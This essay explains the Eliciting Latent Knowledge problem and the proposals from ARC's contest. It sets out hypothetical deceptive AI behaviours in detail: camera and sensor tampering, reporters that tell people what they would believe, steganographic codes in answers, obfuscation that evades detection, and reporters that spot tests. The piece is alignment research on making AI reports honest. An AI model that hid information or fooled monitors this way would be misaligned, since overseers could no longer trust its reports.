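Even if developers train only on scenes that people can label with confidence, every label is still a human judgment about a video and a list of actions, which is what the human simulator computes. To limit the effect of labelling errors, Christiano and colleagues suggest penalizing an answer only when a person judges it clearly worse than some alternative. AI critics could point out how a labeller might be wrong, and developers could recheck the few examples that have an unusually large effect on the reporter. If the reporter needed only 10,000 examples, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be good enough. These measures help only a little, because they stop the human simulator from gaining an advantage by copying mistakes, but it still does as well in training as the direct translator.

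To break the tie, developers need scenes that would fool an observer but that somebody can still label correctly. They could have a trusted person operate the vault by hand, try to fool the people watching, and then supply the labels. The operator would know whether the camera was hacked because they would have planned any hack themselves.

Suppose a person could think of 100 software vulnerabilities in the camera if they tried. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that the camera is working. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the wrong answer, while the direct translator gives the right one, provided the predictor recognised the attack.

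The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer who checks for all 100 vulnerabilities. The operator's plan uses only ideas that people can understand, so a careful enough observer would not be fooled by it. The reporter can't check every idea a person might have, because some problems, such as breaking a code, take too much computation, but it only has to reason as well as it can. Christiano and colleagues argue that it would then miss an attack only when the predictor had missed it too, and the direct translator would also be wrong in those scenes, so the two reporters are tied again.

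An honest reporter and one that has learned to predict the operator's labels differ once the full-strength AI runs the vault. The AI might exploit a fact about transistors to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless to everyone. A human operator could have found that sequence of actions only by luck, and would have been as surprised by the result as anyone watching. So the reporter that predicts the operator's labels would say that the diamond is safe.

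### Teaching the labellers more

The transistor attack works because people lack the knowledge it relies on. Developers could therefore use AI assistants to propose hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results. With the assistants' help, an operator could plan attacks that nobody could have planned before, and label them correctly. A reporter that reasons from people's original understanding would get these scenes wrong.

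The breaker's answer depends on computation, since ARC wants a method that needs only slightly more of it than training the predictor alone. Unlike science, gradient descent can add knowledge that people can't follow, as long as it improves the predictions. Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a more powerful version might take much less computation than training a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. If the same is true of the vault, the developers will use up their computing budget before people understand everything the predictor has learned. A reporter that simulates the best-informed people possible within that budget will get a perfect score in training but still miss attacks that those people would not understand.

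A builder could try to show that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, with similar resources. Christiano and colleagues would accept this as a valid reply, but they did not see how to show it to a breaker who says "no" whenever the builder asks whether people could learn a particular fact.

The limit on cost matters mainly for the predictor. According to one reply under the Alignment Research Center's contest announcement, the reporter might cost about 10% as much to train as the predictor, so doubling the reporter's cost would add only another 10% of the predictor's cost. Changing how the predictor is trained, for example to make it use human concepts, could be a much bigger handicap.

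Imitative generalization, Christiano's earlier proposal, would avoid the slowness of science by using gradient descent to improve people's picture of the world. A model learns what people would predict after any given change to that picture, and the search for the best change penalizes changes that people find improbable. People then use the improved picture to operate the vault and label the scenes. If this works, they get the best understanding that the computing budget allows, and a reporter that simulates less-informed people will make mistakes in training.

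ARC had already found that this leads back to ontology identification, because the model of the world that predicts best may not include diamonds. The word "diamond" might also remain in the model but refer to something else, which is worse if nobody notices.

Christiano and colleagues did not think this left them stuck. They imagine aliens who are simulating our universe and give us the code, enough computing power to run it, and a program that turns the results into video. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the rules in that code. By watching it run, people could perhaps work out within a few years which parts correspond to familiar things. The right correspondence might be obvious once they found it, but ARC wanted to be able to say how people would recognise it for any model a breaker might propose. Otherwise, people would again have a model that predicts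 well without knowing how to get answers out of it.

### Extrapolating, simulating, masking and voting

Contest entrants also proposed getting beyond what people can label today by training the reporter on the judgments of increasingly careful evaluators, in the hope that it would extrapolate to the truth. The Alignment Research Center objected that the reporter might instead learn to simulate an evaluator more careful than any in training. For example, if the training evaluators spend between one and ten days on each scene, the reporter might learn to simulate someone who spends 1,000 days on it, and some tampering could fool that person too.

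Developers could label each judgment with the evaluator's number n, so that the reporter has to reproduce each evaluator's particular mistakes. A reporter that always simulated H(M) would then score badly. But the simplest way to fit this data is probably to model the process that produced the labels. If someone asks such a reporter for the judgment of evaluator number one million, it has to infer where that number came from, and the most likely explanation may be that someone entered it by accident.

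Another proposal was to train in simulated worlds, where developers can look up what really happened. ARC doubted that anyone could build a wide enough range of realistic simulations, and expected a predictor trained only in simulation to do worse than one trained on the real world. If developers trained on both, the reporter could translate honestly in the simulations and predict what a person would say everywhere else. Machine learning might produce better simulators, but developers would then need to solve ELK to find out what was happening inside them.

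Some entrants suggested randomly hiding parts of the input. Suppose a thief puts up a fake screen that later rips, and the reporter cannot see whether the rip is in the video. A human simulator would have to work out what the labeller saw. The Alignment Research Center replied by describing a human simulator that gives its best answer under this uncertainty. It also uses the fact that the labeller must have been confident, because the scene would otherwise not be in the training set. This takes more work than ordinary human simulation but can still take much less than honest translation.

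Entrants also proposed training many reporters, on different data or from different random starting points, and keeping those that agreed with the rest. This helps only if some are honest to begin with. Even then, if 95 out of 100 simulate people and five translate directly, selecting for agreement will favour the simulators. ARC thought that most of the challenge was getting even one direct translator into the group.

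For practical use, Christiano and colleagues preferred to train a varied group of reporters and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. When only one reporter reports tampering that no person would have reported, the most likely explanation is that the others are simulating people. This reasoning fails if developers reward the reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with one another.

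### More sensors and more experiments

Several early proposals relied on the hope that an AI fooling one sensor would leave evidence elsewhere. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* responds to versions of this idea from David Dalrymple, Ramana Kumar, John Maxwell and Rohin Shah.

The owner could install extra sensors, such as a seismograph, and show their readings to the labellers without ever asking the predictor to forecast them. The breaker describes a reporter that predicts the readings of every sensor and then simulates a person who has seen them all. This might not take much more computation than simulating a person who has seen only the camera. The AI might notice the seismograph, or guess from the owner's past behaviour where one is likely to be. When in doubt, it could assume the sensor exists and predict what the person would conclude from the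 reading.

The owner could instead train a model to predict any sensor's reading from a written description, and then ask it about many sensors that were never built. But all its training examples would come from sensors that did exist. If the model detects that a described sensor is not there, it may treat the description as a false entry that someone put in the dataset, and predict accordingly. Even correct predictions might not help, because if the AI would have found and tampered with the sensor, the correct prediction is the tampered reading. Some tampering could defeat every possible sensor. The Alignment Research Center imagines tiny machines that replace everything in the room with imitations. If someone broke an egg, the machines would make the sound of the shell cracking and quickly produce a yolk.

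Another option is to investigate afterwards by asking a second AI to design an experiment that would show something is wrong. The experiment has to use sensors and machinery that may already be compromised. The first AI may need working sensors for its own purposes, but it could hide the real information in fine details of a harmless-looking video. The second AI could also cheat by proposing an "experiment" that tampers with a healthy system to produce a false alarm.

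To tell real alarms from false ones, the owner might count only short experiments as evidence, because revealing old tampering should take fewer steps than tampering from scratch. In ARC's example of how this can fail, tampering that took an AI 10N + 100 steps takes N steps to undo. Tampering that took 200 steps takes only ten to undo, so a short experiment reveals it. But tampering that took 2,100 steps takes 200 to undo, while new tampering can take little more than 100. The owner would therefore find the room with the most extensive tampering less suspicious than a normal one.

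People might also recognise a covert attack by its resemblance to an obvious one. If a plan has to specify what the hacked camera will show, a slightly different plan could make it show something physically impossible. People could then see that the original plan was suspicious without understanding the attack. But some plans might fail completely if anyone changed a single step. In the Alignment Research Center's extreme example, the AI computes a hash, a short code derived from its next 50,000 actions, and installs a device that cuts the power to its motors unless its actions match the code. Changing one action would then prevent the tampering, so people would have no obvious attack to compare with the covert one. A chaotic environment could have a similar effect, because a small change early on would alter what the AI could do later.

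### Rewarding answers that carry information

Developers could reward a property that honest answers have instead of looking for better labels. Suppose two scenes produce the same video, but the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator gives the same answer for both scenes, while the direct translator gives different ones. This suggests rewarding answers that are hard to predict, or that change when the predictor's internal state changes.

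The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed, an arbitrary number that determines a series of random-looking choices. Suppose the video leaves a person 70% confident that a guard is at the door. The reporter turns some of the predictor's activations into a number between 0 and 1, and answers "at the door" if the number is below 0.7. Its answers change with the predictor's state but have nothing to do with the guard. To keep its answers consistent, the reporter can use the seed to pick one whole world that the person considers plausible, and answer every question about that world. In scenes where the person is certain, it still gives the expected answer.

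The direct translator's answers are also useful, unlike random answers. The most common prizewinning proposals therefore gave the reporter's answers to a second AI and rewarded the reporter when that AI did well at a task. Usually the task was to guess the predictor's activations, but some entrants had the second AI predict future observations or act in the physical world, for example by attacking or defending the sensors. The Alignment Research Center found the idea most plausible when the second AI has limited computing power. Answers based on a random seed may in principle contain information about the activations, but it could be too difficult for such an AI to extract.

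Victoria Krakovna, with Varma and Kumar, made the predictor base its forecasts on the reporter's output, so it does worse if the reporter leaves out something important. A human simulator would leave out everything that people fail to notice, while the direct translator would preserve everything that human concepts can express, so the direct translator should have an advantage in scenes that require more than human understanding. Hoagy Cunningham's entry, which he expanded in *elk sub note taking in internal rollouts*, also had the AI write notes for its own use. He agreed with ARC that the proposal's biggest flaw was that the AI could hide information in notes that looked like ordinary human language.

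Steganography is hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. Suppose the reporter answers ten yes-or-no questions that people cannot settle, so nobody can mark any answer wrong. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers, so the reporter can use them to send ten bits of information. Training could lead the reporter and the second AI to develop a code in which each set of answers stands for a different pattern of activations.

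Honest answers would usually carry less. If the true answer to each question is "yes" 90% of the time, independently of the others, one answer carries

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

and all ten carry about 4.7. The code carries more than twice as much, so the second AI does better with it and the reporter earns a higher reward. Honest answers could match the code only if "yes" and "no" were equally likely for every question and no answer helped to predict another. The reporter can send even more through its choice of words. With four ways of saying "yes" and four of saying "no", each answer carries two extra bits, which brings the total to 30.

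Many entrants tried to block these codes. Allowing only "yes" or "no" removes the 20 bits in the wording. Requiring the answers to be consistent removes some of the remaining bits, because the reporter can no longer choose each answer independently. If only 16 of the 1,024 sets of answers are consistent, the reporter can send at most four bits. Finding a code that uses only consistent sets may also take so much computation that answering honestly is easier.

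To defeat these versions, the breaker needs a world where coherent false stories are easy to produce. The Alignment Research Center's example of the dark side of the moon works because events there affect none of the other answers. If the ten questions are about ten separate boulders there, every combination of answers is coherent, so the reporter again has its ten bits.

Developers could drop questions that are obviously irrelevant, but questions about the vault leave the reporter some freedom too. Once people suspect that someone has hacked the camera, they can no longer use the video to tell where anything in the room is. The reporter can then give whatever locations its code requires for the diamond, the robber and the guard. People also cannot settle whether there was any tampering, so the reporter could use that answer to carry part of the message.

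### Being useful to people

Since a second AI could learn a secret code, developers could instead reward the reporter for answers that help people predict the rest of the video. But the human simulator is better at this than the direct translator, because it already has the whole predicted video and tells people whatever they would believe after watching it.

Suppose the diamond is gone and a photograph covers the camera lens. Someone told that the diamond is safe will correctly predict that the camera will show a diamond, while someone told only that it is gone will wrongly expect an empty pedestal. Producing answers that fit all the future video takes extra computation, which might give honesty an advantage. The Alignment Research Center replied that the predictor may be able to work out that the tampering will succeed before it works out what will happen to the diamond, so the reporter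 could settle on the convincing answer early.

Another proposal had the predictor hand part of its work to an AI that reasons with human concepts, possibly much better than any person could. The predictor would stop partway through a forecast, and the reporter would describe the situation in human terms. The other AI would work out what follows, and the reporter would translate the result back for the predictor to use. An honest reporter could save the predictor some work this way, but a human simulator would save none, because it has to do the human reasoning itself before it can describe the situation.

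But the predictor might get more out of the other AI by lying to it. Suppose the predictor needs the result of a long calculation that has nothing to do with people or diamonds. The reporter could describe a room with a computer in the corner running this calculation, and add that what happens next in the room depends on the output. To work out what happens next, the other AI would do the calculation. If the reporter could do this with any calculation the predictor needed, this would be close to the most efficient use of the other AI, but the reporter's descriptions would have almost no connection to what was happening in the vault.

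### Checking answers against one another

A human simulator gives the most convincing answer in each scene separately, so comparing its answers across many scenes may expose it. Two scenes might involve nearly the same actions, with tampering that is obvious in one and invisible in the other. If the reporter mentions only the obvious tampering, developers have reason to be suspicious.

Christiano and colleagues work through an example of a less obvious sign, in which a robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops him. In some scenes, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping him and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that all looks well. Some of the vault's plans include an innocent-looking step, such as repeatedly accessing the same memory location. The predictor has learned that this step can corrupt the camera and raises the chance of tampering to 49%. People can see the step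 but think it makes no difference.

Among plans with this step, the diamond therefore looks safe about half the time. The human simulator's answers reflect that frequency because it has the predicted videos, but it interprets them as a person would. A person who sees a safe-looking diamond thinks successful defence and tampering are equally likely explanations, and seldom believes that both happened. The simulator therefore reports each about 25% of the time. The direct translator reports each as often as it actually happens.

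| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if the two were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.5% | 6% |

The human simulator reports tampering and a safe diamond together much less often than would happen by chance. This pattern comes from how people explain what they see and does not occur in the vault itself. Developers could penalize the pattern without knowing why the memory step matters. They would only need to notice that the diamond looks safe more often than people expect when a plan includes that step.

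The breaker's reporter starts with a person's beliefs and searches for patterns of this kind that the developers might check. When it finds one, it changes some of its answers to cancel the pattern while keeping them consistent with the video. To change them in the right direction, it needs information about where people's expectations are wrong. Getting that information by running the predictor on many scenes could take more computation than translating honestly.

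Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reporter could instead use a third model. If the human Bayes net has size N and the predictor's has size 10¹² × N, this model could have size 2N. When people disagree with this slightly better model, they are probably wrong. The reporter could consult it many times with a tiny fraction of the computation that honest translation needs.

They give a more general reason to expect that cheating is possible. If no false story could pass the checks, passing them would establish the truth. But people usually need more than consistency to choose between explanations, such as a preference for simple theories that have worked before.

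A result from the theory of computation gives some reason to hope that it can. Someone with little computing power can check many more claims by questioning two powerful witnesses who cannot communicate than by questioning one, because each witness has to give answers that fit the other's without knowing what the other was asked. Developers could put a reporter in a similar position by comparing its answers across randomly chosen scenes, since it would have no information about which other scenes each answer had to fit. Keeping a false story consistent across all the scenes might take more computation than telling the truth.

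### How much the breaker has to assume

These counterexamples differ in strength. The random-seed reporter works in any world where simulating people takes much less computation than translating, a condition ARC's standard hard case already included. The simple hidden codes also needed no substantial extra assumption, but the codes made of coherent stories did. ARC acknowledged that a reporter may not always be able to produce such codes with little computation.

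The counterexample to AI assistance is also uncertain. Many entrants proposed using assistants or debates between AIs to produce better labels. ARC's human simulator already simulates the result of a long process in which AI helps people train another AI, which helps them train the next. ARC allowed that this simulation might be slower than honest translation, or might answer every question correctly. To win on this basis, an entrant would have needed a new argument for why the simulation is so complicated, and a way to make sure that its complexity affects training.

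The case against consistency checks is the weakest. Christiano and colleagues called their argument "very far from watertight" and thought it quite possible that some check would make honesty much easier than cheating. They had examined only one family of checks in detail and only sketched the cheating method. During the contest, the Alignment Research Center still considered consistency checks the most likely way for a strategy based on behaviour alone to succeed. The scoring would have to make cheating reliably difficult, probably by using the AI itself to run the checks or to help the people doing the scoring.

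## Can training that looks inside the models make the reporter honest?

If the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in training, a score based on those answers cannot separate them. Christiano and colleagues therefore tried adding a regularizer, a penalty that depends on the reporter's parameters or on the computation it performs. Training then minimizes

error on the questions + λ × penalty,

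where λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. They assume perfect labels, so neither reporter makes avoidable errors in training, and training favours the one with the lower penalty. The builder needs a penalty that is always higher for the human simulator.

### Penalizing complexity

A human simulator has to contain a model of everything people believe about the world, including how each fact bears on the others, and a procedure for reasoning with it. The direct translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's variables to human concepts. The dictionary seems shorter, so developers could favor the direct translator by penalizing complexity. Standard ways of doing this include weight decay, which penalizes large parameters, and early stopping, which ends training before a network has fitted every detail.

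Developers could also train a separate reporter for one narrow question, such as which locations contain diamonds. The translator would then need only a few dictionary entries, while the simulator would still need most of its model of people. If developers could trust this reporter, it would be useful because they could require a general reporter to agree with it.

The breaker's answer is to make the predictor bigger. Let *h* be the number of bits needed to describe the human simulator, and *N* the number of variables in the predictor. The simulator's length depends on what people believe, so *h* stays the same as *N* grows. Suppose the dictionary needs *c* bits for each of the predictor's variables. The penalty then favours the direct translator only if

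λ*cN* < λ*h*, which means *N* < *h*/*c*.

As an invented example, if the simulator takes ten million bits and the dictionary takes one bit for every 1,000 variables, they are equally long at ten billion variables. At ten trillion variables, the dictionary is 1,000 times as long as the simulator. Raising λ doesn't help, because it multiplies both sides of the comparison.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a reporter that has to give the number of people in a room. If the predictor models the room as rigid bodies, the dictionary entry for "person" may be fairly short. The entry gets longer if the predictor uses molecules, and longer still if it uses atoms or fields. They concede that this example is not very realistic and that physics has a limited number of layers, but they expect other mismatches between human and AI concepts to have the same effect.

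They give a more exact version in the Game of Life. In each step, a living cell survives if it has two or three living neighbours, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and every other cell is dead in the next step. The people in this world explain the cell counts they see with objects that follow rules of thumb. For instance, a region they call "Active" emits a D, a small object that moves diagonally, on 2% of steps. The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The human simulator stores the rules of thumb, whose length grows more slowly.

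Suppose there are five objects of *n* cells each. The translator needs one bit per cell, or 5*n* bits in all, and the simulator's rules of thumb take 2,000 + 10√*n* bits. With objects of 13 cells, the translator needs 65 bits and the simulator about 2,036. With objects of 10,000 cells, the translator needs 50,000 bits and the simulator 3,000. The simulator becomes shorter than the translator at about 440 cells per object.

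The simulator might need even less computation. People appear in the predictor's videos, so the predictor already has to model their behaviour, and the reporter could reuse that model. Christiano had earlier treated this reuse as the main danger. In the ELK report, he and his colleagues set that concern aside because a reporter that cannot reuse the predictor's model can still learn its own.

### Penalizing computing time

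The human simulator has to work out what a person would conclude about the whole scene to answer even one question. The direct translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred, so developers could favor it by penalizing reporters that take a long time.

This penalty may also fail if the predictor is big enough, because the translator may have to read a great many variables for each answer. In the Game of Life, the translator has to check every cell of a pattern. If the patterns get larger and people's observations get correspondingly coarser, the time people need to interpret those observations grows more slowly than the time the translator needs to check the cells.

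The simulator's running time, unlike its length, isn't necessarily fixed. Some inferences the simulator might attempt, such as breaking a code, take exponentially long. The predictor has already done a lot of inference to make its forecast, and the translator can reuse the results. A bigger predictor may have done more of this inference, so the translator's speed advantage could grow with the predictor's size.

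To make use of this, developers would need training questions that are hard for the simulator but that the translator answers correctly. Encryption may not supply them, because the predictor might also fail to decode a message that the simulator cannot. Developers would also have to ensure that honest translation saves more time than any other change to the simulator. Christiano and colleagues did not know how to build such a dataset but could not rule one out. They considered this counterexample much more hopeful than their earlier ones and left the idea for further research.

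### Penalizing reliance on late variables

The predictor computes the predicted video last. A direct translator should not need the video, because the predictor must compute what happens to the diamond before it forecasts the video. Developers could therefore penalise the reporter for all the computation that went into the activations it reads. This would favour early, "upstream" variables over the "downstream" video. Developers would also have to penalise the reporter's own computation, since otherwise it could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the forecast itself.

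Suppose the predictor works through events in order and spends one unit of computation on each minute. A robber puts up a fake screen in minute 2 and takes the diamond in minute 5. In minute 20 the screen rips, and the camera shows that the diamond is gone. The direct translator can report that the diamond is gone after five units. The human simulator needs 20, because what a person believes depends on whether the screen ever rips.

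In the counterexample, a more careful robber has a screen that will never rip and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. After two units, it is clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet clear whether the robber will steal it. The breaker describes a reporter that stops as soon as it finds a good argument either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. Here it stops after two units, answers that the diamond is safe, and gets a lower penalty than the direct translator.

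This reporter also does well in training, because people's beliefs about the training scenes are correct and either argument leads to the right answer. If stopping early saves computation in even some of those scenes, training will favour this reporter. Searching for arguments also takes computation, but when the predictor is huge, even a small chance of skipping the rest of the forecast can justify a long search.

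### Penalizing reporters that fit many predictors

The direct translator works only with the predictor it was made for. To find out whether the diamond is in the room, it might check whether that predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. In another predictor those variables could represent anything, so the answers would be gibberish. The human simulator reads only the variables for the video and the actions, so it would work with any predictor that represented those in the same way.

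Christiano and colleagues suggest penalizing a reporter for its length and for the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with. Because nobody could count these predictors directly, their algorithm searches for a simpler predictor that still gets plausible answers from the same reporter. The simpler that predictor is, the more the algorithm penalizes the reporter.

The logarithm is the number of extra bits needed to identify the real predictor once the reporter is known, so a reporter that works with 2⁷⁰⁰⁰ predictors adds 7,000 bits. The total penalty is therefore the number of bits needed to describe the reporter and then the predictor. The translator's parameters help to describe both, much as an English–French dictionary tells someone who knows English a good deal about French.

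To defeat this, the breaker describes a human simulator that has memorized the predictor. Before each answer, the simulator compares a randomly chosen part of the predictor with its stored copy, and gives a nonsensical answer if they differ. This reporter therefore works with exactly one predictor. The check adds little computation, and the only other drawback is the length of the stored copy.

Whether that matters depends on how complicated the predictor is. In the invented example below, the human simulator is 2,000 bits long and the direct translator is 4,000. Each total is the reporter's length plus the bits still needed to identify the predictor.

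| Reporter | Predictor takes 10,000 bits to describe | Predictor takes 500 bits to describe |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 4,000 + 7,000 = 11,000 | at least 4,000 |
| Human simulator | 2,000 + 9,900 = 11,900 | 2,000 + 400 = 2,400 |
| Human simulator with a stored copy | 12,000 + 0 = 12,000 | 2,500 + 0 = 2,500 |

The penalty works for the complicated predictor but not the simple one. The Alignment Research Center's standard hard case already includes a predictor that is huge but simple to describe, like one based on the rules of the Game of Life.

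A realistic predictor may never be that simple. Besides the laws of physics, it needs to know which situations are likely, for example that rooms often contain people, and this knowledge includes everything it knows about human psychology. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this is enough to make the method work, though they do not consider the question completely settled. The human simulator describes people just as fully as the translator does, so any advantage for the translator has to come from the rest of the predictor.

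Christiano and colleagues were also more hopeful about shortening the dictionary. Suppose the predictor models the world in terms of quarks. The reporter could specify only that diamonds are rare, occur in the earth's mantle, and are hard and sparkly, then search for an arrangement of quarks that fits. A few facts might be enough to pick out diamonds, and the reporter's other answers about them would test whether the search had found the right thing. This could make the translator shorter than the human simulator even when the predictor is simple. But the search must not be able to return the human simulator, which also fits everything people believe about diamonds. Christiano and colleagues planned to have machine learning find a rule that excludes it, but they did not know whether such a rule exists.

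### Looking for a model of people inside the reporter

Some contest entrants tried to detect the human simulator directly. A reporter that simulates people should contain something useful for predicting what people do. Developers could train another model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations, and penalize the reporter if that model succeeded. They could also measure how much they had to change the reporter before it predicted people well, or compare its structure with that of a model known to predict people.

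Any such test needs to distinguish predicting what people would say from answering well, since even the direct translator matches what people say about the training scenes. Developers could ask for predictions about cases that were left out of the training set because people are unsure about them, or ask how unsure people would be.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) defeated these proposals with an obfuscated human simulator, whose workings are so scrambled that the model of people inside can't be used for anything else. It gives the same answers as before, but no test finds it useful for predicting people. Cryptographers study an extreme form of scrambling called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody with realistic computing power can tell which one a scrambled version came from. ARC noted that many people thought this was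 possible, but much simpler scrambling would defeat the proposals it had received.

Scrambling makes the human simulator longer and slower, but the breaker can choose a world in which an honest translator is far longer and slower still. If the simulator takes a million bits and scrambling makes it 100 times as long, the breaker needs a world where the honest translator takes more than 100 million bits. Undoing the scrambling can also be harder than learning to predict people from scratch, so access to the reporter doesn't help the testing model.

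A human simulator with a stored copy can avoid the penalty on fitting many predictors, because its check makes it work with only one. Removing the check would make it work with many, so two entrants proposed penalizing any reporter that developers could easily convert by such a change. The same trick defeats this proposal. If the breaker scrambles the whole reporter, nobody can easily find the check and remove it. ARC gave honorable mentions, not prizes, for the idea of testing whether a reporter helps to predict people.

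### Requiring answers to change gradually

Sam Marks proposed penalizing reporters whose answers change a lot when the world changes only a little. In the Alignment Research Center's example, a robber steals the diamond behind a screen that shows a film of the room with the diamond still in it. The robber tries this repeatedly, putting up the screen in 1 second, then 0.5, then 0.25.

Suppose the camera takes 300 pictures a second, or one every 3.3 milliseconds. The ninth attempt takes 3.9 milliseconds, so it leaves a trace in at least one picture. The tenth takes about 2 milliseconds, so the screen can go up entirely between pictures. The world hardly changes between these two attempts, and the direct translator reports both times that the diamond is gone. The human simulator reports that the diamond is gone in the first nine attempts but safe in the tenth.

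To penalize this jump, developers need a measure of how much the world has changed. The obvious measure is the difference between the predictor's activations in the two scenes. Developers could find pairs of scenes with nearly equal activations and penalize the reporter if its answers are far apart. They could ask about things that people expect to change smoothly, such as an object's position and orientation.

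But similar activations can represent very different situations. If the predictor describes the world in sentences, for example, "the robber has left with the diamond" and "the robber has not left with the diamond" differ by only one word. The direct translator then has to change its answer abruptly after a tiny change in the activations, so the human simulator could easily have the lower penalty.

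Developers could try to train the predictor to represent the world more smoothly, for instance by requiring its representation to change gradually over time. But a smooth representation may not always exist, and the world itself can change abruptly. For example, a slightly harder push can get a ball over the top of a hill, so that a few seconds later it is on the other side instead of back where it started. ARC had found no definition of continuity that avoided these problems, or even one that made the direct translator more continuous than the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues had also considered an earlier suggestion by Taylor and colleagues to learn a measure of distance between possible worlds. They sympathized with the intuition but could not turn it into a promising approach.

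### Restricting what the reporter can read

The human simulator needs the activations that represent the video, while the direct translator needs the intermediate results the predictor used to work out the video. Bryan Chen, Holden Karnofsky, Jacob Hilton, Kevin Wang, Maria Shakhova and Thane Ruthenis all proposed ways of using this difference. Some proposals penalized the reporter for reading more activations. Others trained a second model, a reconstructor, to predict the video from the activations the reporter read, and penalized the reporter if the reconstructor succeeded. ARC's replies depend on who chooses the activations.

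If the reporter chooses separately for each scene which activations to use, it can take the same kind of shortcut as the reporter that stops early. One activation might show that a flawless fake video is playing, which is enough to conclude that people will think the diamond is safe, while finding the real diamond might require hundreds. The reconstructor has a similar weakness, because the activations needed to work out what people will believe may sometimes contain less information about the video than those needed to work out the truth.

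Developers could instead decide in advance which small set of activations the reporter reads for each question. In the Game of Life, a question about one place and time might need only the cells nearby. But a predictor may store the same information in different places in different scenes. If it keeps a list of claims about the world, the claim that the diamond is gone might be 12th in one scene and 4,000th in another, depending on the order in which the predictor adds claims. A reporter that always reads the same few entries could not answer the question, so developers would have to go back to letting the reporter choose which activations to read.

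The remaining option is to choose at random. Developers would train many reporters, each with a different random part of the predictor's activations, and hope that some receive enough to translate honestly but too little to simulate a person. Suppose that simulation needs three particular activations and translation needs 20 others. If each reporter receives each activation with probability *p*, the chance that it can translate but not simulate is

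*p*²⁰ × (1 − *p*³).

| Chance of receiving each activation | Can translate | Can simulate a person | Can translate but not simulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | 12.5% | 0.00008% |
| 90% | 12% | 73% | 3.3% |
| 95% | 36% | 86% | 5.1% |
| 99% | 82% | 97% | 2.4% |

With 50%, developers would need over a million reporters to expect a single useful one. With 95%, about one in 20 would be useful, so the gap between 3 and 20 activations does not defeat this proposal on its own. But the breaker can widen the gap. If translation needs three million activations, only about one reporter in 2.7 million can translate but not simulate, even with the best choice of *p*. The breaker can also suppose that the three activations needed for simulation are among those the translator needs, so that every reporter that can translate can also simulate a person. Hiding activations in groups or in a cleverer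 pattern might improve the odds, but ARC thought that the same counterexamples would apply.

### Compressing what the predictor knows

Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and separately the entrant known as "P", proposed letting another model decide what to discard. This model, the compressor, turns the predictor's state into a much shorter summary. The summary has to contain enough information to answer a large set of questions, but not enough to reconstruct the video. Developers could make the summary as short as possible, or penalize the compressor whenever another AI succeeded in predicting the video from the summary. Without the video, the reporter should be less able to infer what people would believe.

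The Alignment Research Center replied that the compressor could do the human simulation itself. It would work out how likely each possible set of answers would seem to a person, and give the most likely sets the shortest codes. In the best possible code, a set of answers with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. If a person who watches the video is 99.9% sure that the diamond is safe, recording "safe" takes about 0.001 bits and recording "stolen" takes about ten. In training, where the person is right, such a code keeps the summaries very short. It also leaves out everything that means nothing to people, though an honest translator might need it. When the camera shows a convincing fake, the summary contains the person's mistake.

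ARC was not sure that a compressor could do this with a realistic amount of computation. The simplest method has to list every possible world, and even 30 yes-or-no questions have about a billion possible sets of answers. In some settings, an approximation that needs little computation comes close to the best code, but ARC acknowledged that relying on one was a further pessimistic assumption. It also thought that compression makes things harder for a dishonest reporter. In practice, it expected the best compressor to use something like direct translation in some places and something more like human simulation in others.

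### Changing the predictor's state

Abram Demski's *ELK Thought Dump* treats ELK as a problem of semantics (how to ascribe meaning) and describes several possible approaches. ARC gave him a prize for a proposal to test what the predictor's variables mean by changing them.

Developers ask the reporter a question and choose an answer different from the one it gives. They look for the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give the chosen answer, and rerun everything the predictor computes from the changed variables. Then they ask the reporter more questions, and people judge whether the answers make sense together.

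Suppose the robber walks out with the diamond, and developers ask what would have happened if a guard had stopped him in minute 3. With a direct translator, the smallest change should alter the predictor's beliefs about the robber, so when the predictor runs again, he is still in the room in minute 4. With a human simulator, the smallest change may alter only the predicted pictures for minute 3. The predictor works out minute 4 from the state of the room, not from those pictures, so the robber still walks out with the diamond. People would notice that this doesn't fit with a guard having stopped him.

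This works best if each answer depends on a fixed set of variables, because developers then know what to change. ARC had already argued that a fixed set is impossible in general. Without one, the breaker can describe a reporter that detects the test. The reporter monitors a fixed part of the predictor's computation, which ARC calls the signal. As long as the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a person who has seen the video. If someone has altered the signal, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded message, such as "suppose the guard had stopped him", and simulates a person answering questions about that imagined case.

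Writing a short message into the signal can be a much smaller change than altering everything the predictor believes about the robber, so a search for the smallest change will find the signal. The resulting answers will also be consistent with each other, because they are what a person would say about the imagined case.

### Training reporters for a series of predictors

Derek Shiller, Oam Patel, and Beth Barnes with Nate Thomas proposed starting with a predictor so simple that honest translation is the easiest way to answer questions. Developers would then train a series of predictors, each slightly more powerful than the last, and give each one its own reporter. They would penalize only how much each reporter differs from the previous one.

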